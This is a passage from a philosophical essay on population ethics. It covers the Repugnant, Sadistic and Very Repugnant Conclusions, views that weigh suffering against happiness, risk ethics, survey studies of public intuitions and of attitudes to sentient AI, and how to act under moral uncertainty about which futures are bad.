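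Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid this conclusion, because Parfit also reached it from principles that don't mention totals. His argument, the Mere Addition Paradox, has two steps:

1. Start with the 10^20 people at +1. Raise each of them to 1.001, and add 10^23 people at +0.01. Everyone who already existed is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the world seems no worse.
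2. Now give everyone a welfare of 0.012. The average rises slightly, from about 0.011, and all inequality disappears, so the world seems better.

Everyone now has a life barely worth living, and this world is apparently better than the one we started with. We can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting one of the steps or denying that "better than" is transitive.

Someone who holds a critical-level view rejects the first step. With a critical level of 0.5, each newcomer at +0.01 makes the world worse by 0.49. But the view creates a problem when we judge whole futures. Suppose that the small animals in the worked future have slightly good lives, at +0.1 each, and count as much as people. With a critical level of 0.2, they still subtract 10^22 from the total, exactly as they did when their lives were slightly bad. If the future also contained no agony, nobody in it would have a bad life, yet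 its value would still be large and negative. It would be odd to call that future dominated by suffering.

With the same critical level, each person in lifelong agony subtracts 1.2 from the total, so adding 10^21 such people would be better than adding the 10^23 animals with slightly good lives. This is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones.

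The average view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If 10^20 people already flourish, adding 10^17 people in agony lowers average welfare from 1 to 0.998. Adding 10^18 people with lives half as good as the others' lowers it to 0.995, so the average view favours adding the people in agony. Variable-value views behave like the average view once a population is large. According to *Revisiting variable value population principles*, any such principle that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, given a relatively mild assumption about how these principles behave in the limit.

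*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) contains a broader proof that no ranking of populations can rule out certain weak versions of both conclusions while satisfying three other conditions. One of these conditions is, roughly, that an extra life at some welfare level would make the world neither better nor worse. One reply is that the weak version of the Repugnant Conclusion isn't very repugnant, since a huge population just above a high critical level would have decent lives. But the higher we set that level, the more good lives we have to count as making the world worse.

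Background populations make the Repugnant Conclusion even harder to avoid. If 10^27 neutral lives already exist, adding 10^20 people at +1 raises the average by one ten-millionth, while adding 10^23 people at +0.01 raises it by about one millionth. The average view therefore favors adding the larger population, despite its poorer lives. *Why Variable-Population Social Orderings Cannot Escape the Repugnant Conclusion* (2019) claims that no ranking used in population economics avoids the conclusion in every instance.

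If that is right, the fact that the total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion is no special reason to reject it. Knutsson thinks the whole debate starts from a mistake, and denies that population ethics is especially difficult. He is inclined to think that no life can be above zero, and on that view we can't construct the two happy populations that Parfit compares. Someone who holds this view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up anything else, but if she adds up suffering, she still has to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion about barely bad lives.

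### Whether it is good to create happy people

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues against the Asymmetry. He thinks any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good argument that it is good to create a flourishing one. He also asks readers to imagine some happy children who each go on to a life full of love and accomplishment. He finds it intuitive that their existence makes the world at least a little better, even apart from their effects on others.

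Vinding replies that some arguments support only the first claim. He argues that suffering is a problem for the person who suffers, while the absence of happiness is a problem only if somebody misses it, and nobody misses the happiness of a person who never exists. He also finds the example of the children ambiguous. They already exist, so our approval may come from wanting their lives to continue well, and many people who accept the Asymmetry want that too. These people deny only that it would have been good, for its own sake, to create the children.

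Vinding is right that the example mixes the two questions. We can separate them by imagining two distant planets, one that stays lifeless and one that comes to hold a happy civilisation whose existence affects nobody else. Knutsson thinks it unreasonable to call a lifeless planet, or its staying lifeless, a disaster. That is plausible, but MacAskill can accept it and still say that the lifeless planet is neither good nor bad and that the happy one is good. To support the Asymmetry, we would have to think that the happy planet is no better than the lifeless one, which is harder to accept.

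Vinding's other criticism applies even if MacAskill is right about the happy planet. Creating happy people could be good, but not good enough to make up for creating miserable ones. In a very large future, even a tiny minority of extremely bad lives would be an enormous number. Vinding asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the unrelenting suffering of trillions, and calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". The worked future raises the same problem on a larger scale. Someone can agree with MacAskill that each of the 10^20 flourishing people is a gain, and still reject that future because they have an N-ratio above 1,000 or hold a lexical view.

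MacAskill's chapter on population ethics discusses the Repugnant Conclusion at length, but, as Vinding points out, neither of the two populations it compares needs to contain any miserable lives. So we can learn very little about how a person weighs happiness against misery from her reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

A related conclusion does require that comparison. On the total view, replacing any population of wonderful lives with any number of terrible ones makes the world better, as long as enough lives barely worth living are added too. Arrhenius (2003) argued in *The very repugnant conclusion* that no population axiology can satisfy five plausible conditions, one of which is avoiding this result.

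For example, we could replace 10^20 flourishing people with 10^22 people in lifelong agony and 2 × 10^24 people at +0.01. The agony subtracts 10^22 and the barely good lives add 2 × 10^22, so the total is 10^22, a hundred times the old one. Yet nobody flourishes now, and a hundred people are in agony for each person who used to flourish.

Arrhenius's other conditions are hard to give up. One of them, Dominance Addition, is the principle that a world doesn't get worse if everyone in it becomes better off and we add people with good lives. It underlies the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox. Some philosophers accept the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion, so they aren't moved by impossibility proofs that assume we must avoid it. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) replaces that assumption with a weaker and more convincing condition, and the conditions still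 conflict.

MacAskill has since taken up the problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft he wrote as part of joint work with Tarsney. It begins with four implications of the total view that he finds very unintuitive, the first of which is the Very Repugnant Conclusion. His proposed solution starts from a different objection, that on most theories the best use of a universe's resources would be to make endless copies of whichever life produces the most welfare. He thinks a future with many kinds of excellent life would be better.

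On MacAskill's view, each good experience adds value to a small region in a space of possible kinds of experience. Further experiences of nearly the same kind add less and less. In a simplified version, an amount of welfare *x* in one region produces a value of *x*/(*x* + 1). One unit gives 0.5, three units give 0.75, and no amount gives more than 1. MacAskill also assumes that barely good experiences can add value in only a small part of the space. No number of barely good lives can therefore match a varied population of wonderful ones, so the view avoids both repugnant conclusions. He says he chose this assumption partly because it has that effect.

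Suffering is much harder for him to handle. If it adds up without limit while happiness doesn't, a large enough future will be bad even if only a tiny share of its people suffer. If the limit on happiness equalled the value of 10^16 flourishing lives, the 10^17 people in agony would make the future in the worked example terrible, however many more people flourished. Whether a future is good would then depend on the number of people suffering, as on the Asymmetry, rather than on their share of the population, as on the total view.

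If there is also a limit to how bad suffering can make a world, MacAskill's view faces what he calls the "cheap suffering" problem. In a world that already contains enough torment, it could be better to add any given amount of similar torment, together with one barely good life, than to do nothing. He regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. He is somewhat inclined to think that a hell with a different torture for each victim is worse than one in which everybody suffers in the same way, though he finds this less clear than the value of variety among good lives. Even if variety matters, the last victim of a familiar torture suffers as much as the first, and it is hard to see why her suffering should count for almost nothing because others have had the same experience.

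### Imposing risks for other people's benefit

Under all of these theories, how good or bad a future is depends on the lives in it. We can also ask whether the people who bring a future about treat others acceptably. Knutsson takes this approach in his 2025 article. He draws on the ethics of risk rather than a general theory such as utilitarianism, and argues that exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering is especially hard to justify when they haven't consented and only others stand to gain a "pure benefit".

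Knutsson calls a benefit pure if it doesn't reduce anything bad. Entertainment often isn't a pure benefit, because it relieves boredom. A possible example is making someone's meal more pleasurable, with no other effects. Another is the supposed benefit of being created and having a good life, since a person who doesn't yet exist has no troubles to relieve.

In his main example, we find a badly injured person who will be in chronic pain unless she gets urgent treatment. It seems right to drive her to hospital faster than usual, even though this slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. It would be wrong, or at least much harder to justify, to drive that way only to make someone's pleasure more intense.

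The example changes the size of the benefit as well as its kind, since escaping chronic pain presumably matters far more than a somewhat stronger pleasure. In a fairer test, the drive would give someone decades of extraordinary happiness without relieving any discontent. Many people would probably still be more reluctant to endanger pedestrians for this than for relief from chronic pain, but the contrast is weaker. Knutsson's argument requires only that pure benefits justify less risk, and the example supports that claim better than the claim that they justify none.

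Other features can make a risk harder to justify. An old hermit who swims for pleasure and might drown does nothing very objectionable, because he chooses the risk and nobody else is affected. If someone risks another person's life to make a fortune for himself, the victim hasn't chosen the risk, can't gain from it, and has no say in the decision. Knutsson finds most of these features in attempts to settle space in order to create happy lives. Such attempts could harm people alive now who haven't agreed to them. If things go badly, the people who suffer probably won't be the ones who would have flourished had things gone well, so they will have been exposed to torment for the sake of people who never exist.

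Consent is relevant to people who don't yet exist, although they can neither give nor refuse it. If we bury poisonous waste that will injure people born in two centuries, they have a complaint against us even though we couldn't have asked them. The more serious difficulty is that we can suppose the waste's victims would have existed anyway and been healthier without it, whereas someone whom a civilisation creates would otherwise not have existed. We therefore can't show that she was wronged by comparing her with a healthier version of herself.

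The philosopher Seana Shiffrin avoids this comparison. As Singh explains in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, Shiffrin identifies harm with certain bad conditions, such as pain, disability or a broken limb, whether or not the person would otherwise have been better off. A rescuer who breaks a drowning man's arm while saving him both harms and benefits him. We may harm people in this way without their consent to save them from something worse, but normally not to give them a pure benefit. She thinks it would be wrong to break an unconsenting person's arm to give him a supernormal memory or twenty extra IQ points.

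In Shiffrin's parable, a rich man flies over an island and drops cubes of gold to neighbours who don't need money. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The victim may be better off overall, but the rich man imposed a serious risk on people who never agreed to it and weren't in danger. Shiffrin thinks we can describe ordinary procreation in similar terms.

This seems to prove too much, since every child faces some risk of a terrible life and no child agrees to it. Parents might reply that they can presume their child's consent, because most people are glad to be alive. Singh rejects this reply. We can presume that an unconscious patient would agree to an operation that prevents greater harm, but he doesn't think we can presume agreement to serious harm for the sake of a pure benefit. Yet we hesitate with existing people partly because we could usually ask them first.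 We can't ask people before they exist, and once they exist it is too late not to create them, so it isn't obvious that the same standard applies.

Shiffrin thinks procreation is morally problematic but not always wrong. In her view, it is wrong if parents don't undertake to share or relieve the burdens their child will face. Singh doubts that a promise of later help can make an otherwise impermissible harm permissible. But even if Shiffrin is right, the civilisation in the worked future would find her condition hard to meet. Parents can comfort a child through an illness, but the 10^17 people in agony suffer for their whole lives without relief, whatever anyone promised them.

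Knutsson doesn't call for a ban on having children either. He thinks good enough reasons can justify having a child without its consent, and children often reduce problems for others, such as by supporting older people. A one in a thousand chance of lifelong agony is a lot to impose on anyone, but if an ordinary child's chance were one in a million, the parents would need much less justification. Even so, a hundred million births at that rate would produce about a hundred such lives, so the argument gives at least some reason against ordinary procreation.

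Knutsson concludes that efforts to prevent extinction or create happy populations should generally be limited to measures that don't increase the risk of vast, severe suffering. Someone can accept this and still think that the future in the worked example is better than an empty universe. That person would be glad to learn that such a civilisation had arisen by chance in a distant galaxy, but would think it wrong to found one. They might judge the founders less harshly if the founders had left a dying planet to save their children, because the benefit would no longer be pure, even though the same 10^17 people would spend their lives in agony.

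## What surveys show about people's values

People who defend a way of adding up lives often say that most of us find it intuitive, but until recently hardly anyone had checked. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people answer questionnaires for small payments. The team included Althaus, who proposed the N-ratio, and Mogensen.

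### How many happy people it takes

In the first experiment, one group imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants stated what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not. The average answer was 76 percent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

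A second group imagined that everyone in the world spent part of their life in each state, and wanted 75 percent of that life to be happy. Participants asked for almost the same ratio whether or not the people who suffered also got the happiness. That distinction matters a great deal to Richard Ryder, and people who compared the two versions of the question might still agree with him, since each participant saw only one.

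The three-to-one ratio could just mean that torture seems more intense than falling in love. In another experiment, the researchers told 278 participants about mild happiness and mild unhappiness that were equally intense, so that anyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as neutral overall. The average answer fell to 62 percent, so participants still wanted about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. But the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51, much as a classical utilitarian would.

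Even this smaller asymmetry may come from the wording. Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* summarises two expert reviews of the paper. In one, Stijn Bruers points out that participants said what would make a world positive but were not asked what would make it negative. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might require 62 percent happy people to call a world positive and 62 percent unhappy people to call it negative, and regard anything in between as neither. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none, so this explanation remains untested.

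Another experiment gives a stronger reason not to read these percentages as exchange rates. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with −1 and +1 as very mild feelings. Each participant then considered one of four worlds. The last column shows the share of happy people at which welfare adds up to zero, if "mild" means level 1 and "extreme" means level 100.

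| The two groups in the world | Average share of happy people wanted | Share at which welfare adds up to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy and extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy and extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy and mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy and mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

Participants wanted more happy people when the suffering was extreme, but their answers changed far less than the scale did. If we took the second row literally, fewer than five people at +1 would make up for one at −100, so a unit of suffering would count for less than a twentieth of a unit of happiness. In the third row, it would count for about 160 times as much. The groups are unlikely to have had such different values. More probably, participants wanted a clear majority to be happy, adjusting it only a little for intensity.

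People ask for a much higher ratio of happy to suffering people when they imagine causing the outcome. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* (Contestabile, 2022) describes a pilot study in which the same researchers asked about a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant would push the button only if there were at least 1,000 happy people, or 100 for each person who suffers.

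In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that people might feel the same way about settling space, though it would like studies that ask them directly. A reluctance to cause harm could also explain the higher ratio.

### Adding people, and thinking longer

Most participants didn't share the Asymmetry, the view that creating a happy life is at best neutral. In one experiment, 369 people rated how adding one person would change a world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. Adding an extremely happy person to an empty world scored 5.6 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 2.4, almost equally far from 4. Both effects were weaker but still symmetrical when the world already held ten billion people with neutral lives.

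An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought it mattered whether the child's life would be full of suffering and whether it would be full of happiness, while 15 percent thought only the suffering mattered. This undermines the claim that the Asymmetry is common sense. It doesn't affect Vinding's argument that nobody misses the happiness of a person who never exists, since that argument doesn't depend on how many people agree. Bruers expects people's answers to change with the options on offer. They might find the Asymmetry more attractive if they saw that it could help avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

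Participants also valued extra happy people less as populations grew. In another experiment, 789 people chose between two civilisations, one ten times as large as the other, where everyone in both was equally happy or equally unhappy. When everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers increased. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people.

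Worry about crowding may explain some of this. The researchers told participants that neither civilisation would run short of resources or space, and excluded people who didn't accept this, but several participants still mentioned crowding.

The experiments suggest conflicting judgments about the people in the worked example's future. About 99.9 percent of them flourish, far more than the 76 percent that participants wanted on average. That is a thousand flourishing people for each one in agony, which is also enough for the median participant in the button study. But if extra happy people stop adding value at around a billion, while extra unhappy people keep making things worse, the 10^17 people in agony should make this future terrible. No experiment included a mixed population anywhere near that size.

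In two of the experiments, the researchers told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. One choice was between 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 and a billion people at +50. On a scale from 1 (definitely the smaller population) to 7 (definitely the larger), those who followed their first reaction averaged 2.9 and those who reflected averaged 3.6. Those who reflected were more favourable to the population with more total happiness, though on average they still preferred the smaller, happier one.

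Another choice was between 1,000 people at −100 and those same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more at −90. Participants tended to prefer the second population, which has higher average welfare, even though it has almost twice as much suffering and each added life is close to the worst imaginable. Thinking longer made no statistically significant difference to the choices about unhappy populations. Yet when the researchers asked in general terms, participants said it was bad for unhappy people to come into existence, even if they would be less unhappy than the average.

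People may have preferred higher averages partly because they had difficulty with the arithmetic. In a separate experiment, only 47 percent of participants recognised that 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40 have the same total happiness. But the participants who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly also preferred the higher average. The researchers never asked anyone to reflect before stating what share of people should be happy, so we don't know whether the three-to-one ratio would change if people thought about it longer.

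### A negative total for humanity

Contestabile uses the asymmetry to argue that suffering already outweighs happiness among humans. His data come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. The answers from 2005 to mid-2011, published in the World Happiness Report, average 5.3, slightly above the middle.

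He treats step 5 as zero, measures how far each person is above or below it, and multiplies the distances below it by a weight. The weight is 3 at the bottom of the ladder, because people in the 2022 experiments wanted about three happy people for each extremely unhappy one. The weight falls evenly to 1.5 at step 4, the approximate ratio for mild feelings.

| Step | Share of people (%) | Distance from 5 | Weight | Share × distance × weight |
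|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | −5 | 3 | −25.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −4 | 2.625 | −26.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | −3 | 2.25 | −31.7 |
| 3 | 9.5 | −2 | 1.875 | −35.6 |
| 4 | 12.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −18.8 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 14.7 | +1 | 1 | +14.7 |
| 7 | 11.9 | +2 | 1 | +23.8 |
| 8 | 9.7 | +3 | 1 | +29.1 |
| 9 | 3.3 | +4 | 1 | +13.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | +5 | 1 | +16.5 |

Happiness adds up to 97.3 and weighted suffering to about 137.9, so suffering makes up 58.6 percent of the total. Without the weights, suffering would add up to only 64.1. Contestabile considers his result conservative, partly because the poll tends to miss people who are homeless, displaced or seriously ill.

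The result is sensitive to the weights. If every step below 5 has the same weight, the total turns negative only when that weight exceeds about 1.52. At 1.5, the figure Contestabile uses for mild suffering, the total is still very slightly positive. The higher weights come from the comparison between torture and falling in love, where participants may have been reacting partly to torture's greater intensity. The distances on the ladder are already supposed to measure intensity, so the calculation may count it twice. In the experiment that varied intensity, the ratios hardly followed the scale used there, so it isn't clear that we can multiply them by steps on the ladder, which is a different scale.

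The choice of zero point matters even more. The next table shows how heavily suffering would have to count for the total to turn negative, based on the same answers.

| Step treated as zero | Weight above which the total is negative |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 57 |

In a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, 128 people said where on a scale from 0 to 10 they would be neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. Their average answer was 5.3, which is some evidence for putting the zero point there. But MacAskill thinks life becomes worth living much lower down, perhaps at 1 or 2. Contestabile replies that these are different thresholds. The first is where happiness and suffering balance, and the second is where people begin to prefer living to not existing, which they may do even when they suffer more than they enjoy.

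That distinction is sound, but which threshold to use depends on the purpose. The balance test compares a future with an empty one, so the relevant threshold is the level at which a life is worth living. Participants in the 2022 experiments likewise judged whether it would be better for a world to exist than not. If only happiness can make a life worth living, as Contestabile supposes, the two thresholds are the same. Some people evidently disagree, since in one of the 2022 experiments 67 of the 613 people recruited refused to accept that lives below zero on the happiness scale are not worth living.

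The ladder is also a doubtful measure of suffering. According to research that Contestabile cites, its wording tends to make people think of wealth and status, so a cheerful person in a poor village might choose step 3, while the cluster headache patients in the OPIS survey put their lives above the middle of a similar scale. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, instead of using the ladder, raises the average by about half a point. This has the same effect as lowering the zero point to 4.5, so the total would be negative only if suffering counted for more than 2.7 times as much as happiness.

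Contestabile answers that people with low scores do report more stress and distress, and that optimists who say the world is getting happier rely on the same data. He is also right that giving happiness and suffering equal weight is a value judgement, which most reports on wellbeing don't defend. But his own conclusion depends on where the scale's zero point is set and how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness, and the surveys establish neither.

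### Whether the public counts AI systems and animals

Few people in these surveys would reject the worked future for having too few happy people if they counted only the humans. If they also counted the digital workers, only about 1 percent of the population would be happy. So most people's judgment of this future depends less on how they weigh suffering than on whether they think the workers can suffer.

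The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has tracked American adults' views on sentient AI since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) covers its first 3,500 responses, from 2021 and 2023. Moral concern for the wellbeing of AI systems was higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and had risen further by 2023. That year, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. According to Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median respondent in 2023 guessed that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

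The next wave took place in late 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the answers of 1,099 adults whom the polling company Ipsos recruited to match the national population.

| Question | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist now? | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | 35% | 25% | 40% |

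These figures measure people's opinions, not the probability that digital workers are sentient. If 35 percent of people think sentient AI is possible, the chance of it could still be higher or lower than 35 percent, and few of those people will have studied the question.

Among those with an opinion, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023. Most of the public doesn't seem to want a future with sentient digital workers. But people could support a ban out of concern for the AIs, fear of what the AIs would do, or both. Someone who supports it only out of fear might not mind if the workers suffered.

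Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, using the site's option for a representative sample. Answers from the two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI, only 11 percent of them thought sentient AIs already existed, and 57 percent supported the ban. They were also more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI, but the measured demographic differences explained only about 4 percent of the gap in moral concern, so we can't correct for the gap by adjusting for age or politics. The 2022 experiments on population ethics relied on similar websites, so their averages may not match the country's either, let alone the world's.

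The 2022 experiments described only people, so they don't show how participants would weigh the small wild animals in the worked future. Behaviour is a poor guide to this, because a person can eat meat, as 90 percent of the Ipsos sample did, and still think that an animal's pain matters.

### Values that affect both the harm and the record

A society's values influence what it does. Sentience Institute uses the term "world-making" for how imagined futures with AI affect the real one, through culture, design, engineering and policy. A government may ban sentient AI if most voters want it to, while companies can run as many programs as they like if most voters think programs can't feel anything.

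Values also determine which harms a society records. The Gallup World Poll interviews people aged 15 and over, so its averages exclude young children and farmed chickens. Chickens can't answer questions, but a society that thought their suffering important could find other evidence of it and publish the results next to the human figures.

In the worked future, both effects could come from the same belief. Suppose the civilisation is convinced that its digital workers feel nothing, so it builds 10^22 of them and surveys only the people. The people's average welfare is 0.998, almost the highest possible on the scale in the table of populations. If the workers are in fact sentient, including them would lower the average to about −0.09. The more mistaken the civilisation is about its workers, the more of them it may build, and its reports will still look excellent because they record no harm,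 so they give it no reason to change.

A ban on sentient AI could change what companies build without making records of digital suffering more accurate, because it would give companies another reason to train their AI workers never to complain. Official statistics might then show very little digital suffering, even in a society that cared about it.

### From what people value to what is right

The second reviewer in Reinstein's summary, an anonymous experimental economist, objects to using averages to say what "people believe". In the experiment with equally intense feelings, the average of 62 percent combined many people who wanted a bare majority with others who wanted far more, so it may not be a compromise either group would accept. The reviewer also notes that nobody has experience choosing between populations. Participants may have given the answer that seemed socially appropriate,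 or one close to random.

This problem is worse with very large numbers. If people will pay hardly any more to save a hundred times as many birds, their reactions are probably a poor guide to how much worse 10^17 lives of agony are than a million.

No survey samples those with the most at stake. In the example future, they would be the 10^17 people in agony, the small wild animals and perhaps the digital workers, none of whom exist yet. Contestabile suspects that survey participants in comfortable circumstances underestimate how bad other people's suffering is. He considers giving more weight to the judgements of people with more empathy and experience, but decides against it because ordinary intuitions are more likely to win broad acceptance. Broad acceptance matters if the aim is to persuade people, but it doesn't make those intuitions more accurate.

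Caviola and colleagues also warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from their results. They think the results are useful mainly because philosophers rely on intuitions too, and knowing where an intuition comes from can help us decide whether to trust it. For instance, people may prefer the higher average because they use a mental shortcut, imagining one life with that mixture of happiness and suffering and ignoring how many other lives there are.

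If that is the explanation, we have a reason to discount participants' choice to add 1,000 people at −90. Most philosophers would discount it anyway, and participants themselves rejected the idea when the researchers put it in general terms. But we need an argument about which answer is right before we prefer their general one to their specific one, and surveying more people wouldn't provide it.

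## Acting when people disagree about which futures are bad

Surveys can't show who is right about the worked future, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever people believe or want. If so, one classification of futures is correct, and the three people who added up the worked future can't all be right. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Althaus argues that, if anti-realists are right, N-ratios and E-ratios always belong to a particular person, and there is no further fact about what those ratios ought to be.

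Someone who learns that their E-ratio is far from everyone else's should worry that they have overlooked some evidence. A realist with an unusual N-ratio should worry for the same reason, but an anti-realist has less cause to, because on their view there is no correct N-ratio that the majority could be closer to.

### Whether people would come to agree

The dispute might end if people thought about it for long enough, perhaps with help from AI advisers that were better at philosophy than any human. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* essay series, gives several reasons to doubt this. One is that people agree about a good deal now, but few have reflected much, and their views may diverge as they reflect more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after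 a hundred miles. Hedonists and desire theorists, for example, both want to cure diseases, but they might disagree if they could design whole lives, because the hedonist might choose a uniform bliss in which nobody wants anything in particular.

If moral realism is true, the correct view may seem alien to most people. They might accept it but not act on it, just as many people decide they ought to give more to charity and then don't. Tomasik points to brilliant people who know how much suffering meat causes and eat it anyway. He doubts that there is any moral truth, and thinks that even if there were, a superintelligent AI needn't care about it. Some realists hold that believing a moral claim always motivates us to act on it, but if so, people might prefer not to find out which view is correct.

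If anti-realism is true, people might still want the same things after ideal reflection. Forethought thinks this is unlikely because ethics leaves so many choices open. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce the most happiness from a given amount of resources.

These arguments are about agreeing on the best futures, which is harder than agreeing on the bad ones. Two people can both reject a future full of torture even if they agree on nothing else. Althaus suspects that nearly everyone would call many possible futures terrible, but that there may be almost none that nearly everyone would call wonderful. The future in the worked example fits neither group, because most of its people flourish and most of its possible suffering belongs to beings that some people don't count.

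### How moderate assumptions combine

A person can reject the future in the worked example without holding extreme views. Suppose a small wild animal has a moral weight of 0.005 and the digital workers have a 0.05 probability of being sentient. Each figure is half of what it would take for that group alone to outweigh the flourishing people.

| Who counts | Expected total |
|---|---|
| People only | +9.99 × 10^19 |
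| People and animals | +4.99 × 10^19 |
| People and digital workers | +4.99 × 10^19 |
| All three | −10^17 |

The animals and the workers each subtract 5 × 10^19. Together they exactly cancel the value contributed by the flourishing people, so the 10^17 people in agony make the total negative.

An N-ratio above 1 can combine with these assumptions too. If an animal has moral weight *w*, the workers have probability *p* of being sentient, and the N-ratio is *N*, the expected total is negative when

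*N* × (0.001 + 100*w* + 10*p*) > 1.

With *w* = 0.003, *p* = 0.02 and *N* = 2, the left side is 1.002. If we change any one of these to the value an optimist would choose (0 for *w* or *p*, 1 for *N*), the total becomes clearly positive. So an optimist could correctly show that each worry alone isn't enough to make the future bad, and still reach the wrong conclusion. But a total this close to zero isn't a firm reason for pessimism either. In the table, lowering the animals' weight from 0.005 to 0.004 raises the total to nearly +10^19.

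Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, consider a different way moral mistakes can combine. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with almost no suffering among animals or digital beings, and compare it with the best future humanity could realistically achieve. On the total view it is almost worthless by comparison, because it leaves about 20 billion reachable galaxies unused. A hedonist might regret that its people spend their time on art and friendship when machines could produce far more bliss.

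To show how much one flaw can matter, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating a future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value of a future is only about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5. Even a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034.

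Because no factor can fall below zero, this model can't produce a future that is worse than nothing. It measures missed opportunities, and a future can miss nearly all of them without containing any suffering. Suffering matters more on another view Moorhouse and MacAskill consider, which sets separate but equal limits on how much value good things can add and how much bad things can subtract. If a utopia around one star is enough to get more than halfway to the first limit, an equal amount of misery is enough to get more than halfway to the second. A civilisation could then fill every reachable galaxy with flourishing people and still lose over half of its possible value because of misery around a single star.

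### Acting on several theories at once

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can value each option under each theory, multiply each value by the probability that the theory is correct, and add up the results. Suppose Clara is 99 percent confident that only humans count, and gives the remaining 1 percent to the view that every being counts equally. The first view values the future in the worked example at about +10^20 and the second at about −1.1 × 10^22, so the total is about −10^19. By this method, she should reject a future that she is almost certain is very good. As with Pascal's bugging, the view with the most at stake determines the result even if it is probably false.

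Clara's two views at least use the same units. Theories often don't, and Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much depends on the way we convert them. They compare two options:

- The cautious option gives a 5 percent chance of the best future, a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance of extinction.
- The ambitious option gives a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia.

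They then evaluate outcomes on three versions of utilitarianism, and set extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on each. If the dystopia is the worst future possible, the options have these values:

| Limits on value | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| On both good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
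| On good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

If each theory is equally likely, the cautious option averages 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. If we instead rescale the theories so that each has the same distance between its worst and best futures, all the numbers in the last row shrink and the ambitious option comes out slightly ahead, 0.17 to 0.14.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find both conversions implausible because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that the part of it we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using either conversion would have had to cut the influence of the theory without limits over the same choice to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer two other conversions, but draw no firm conclusion about which to use. The first gives each theory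 the same spread of values across possible outcomes, and it slightly favours the cautious option. The second compares the theories in pairs, looking for outcomes on which they seem to agree, and it strongly favours the ambitious option.

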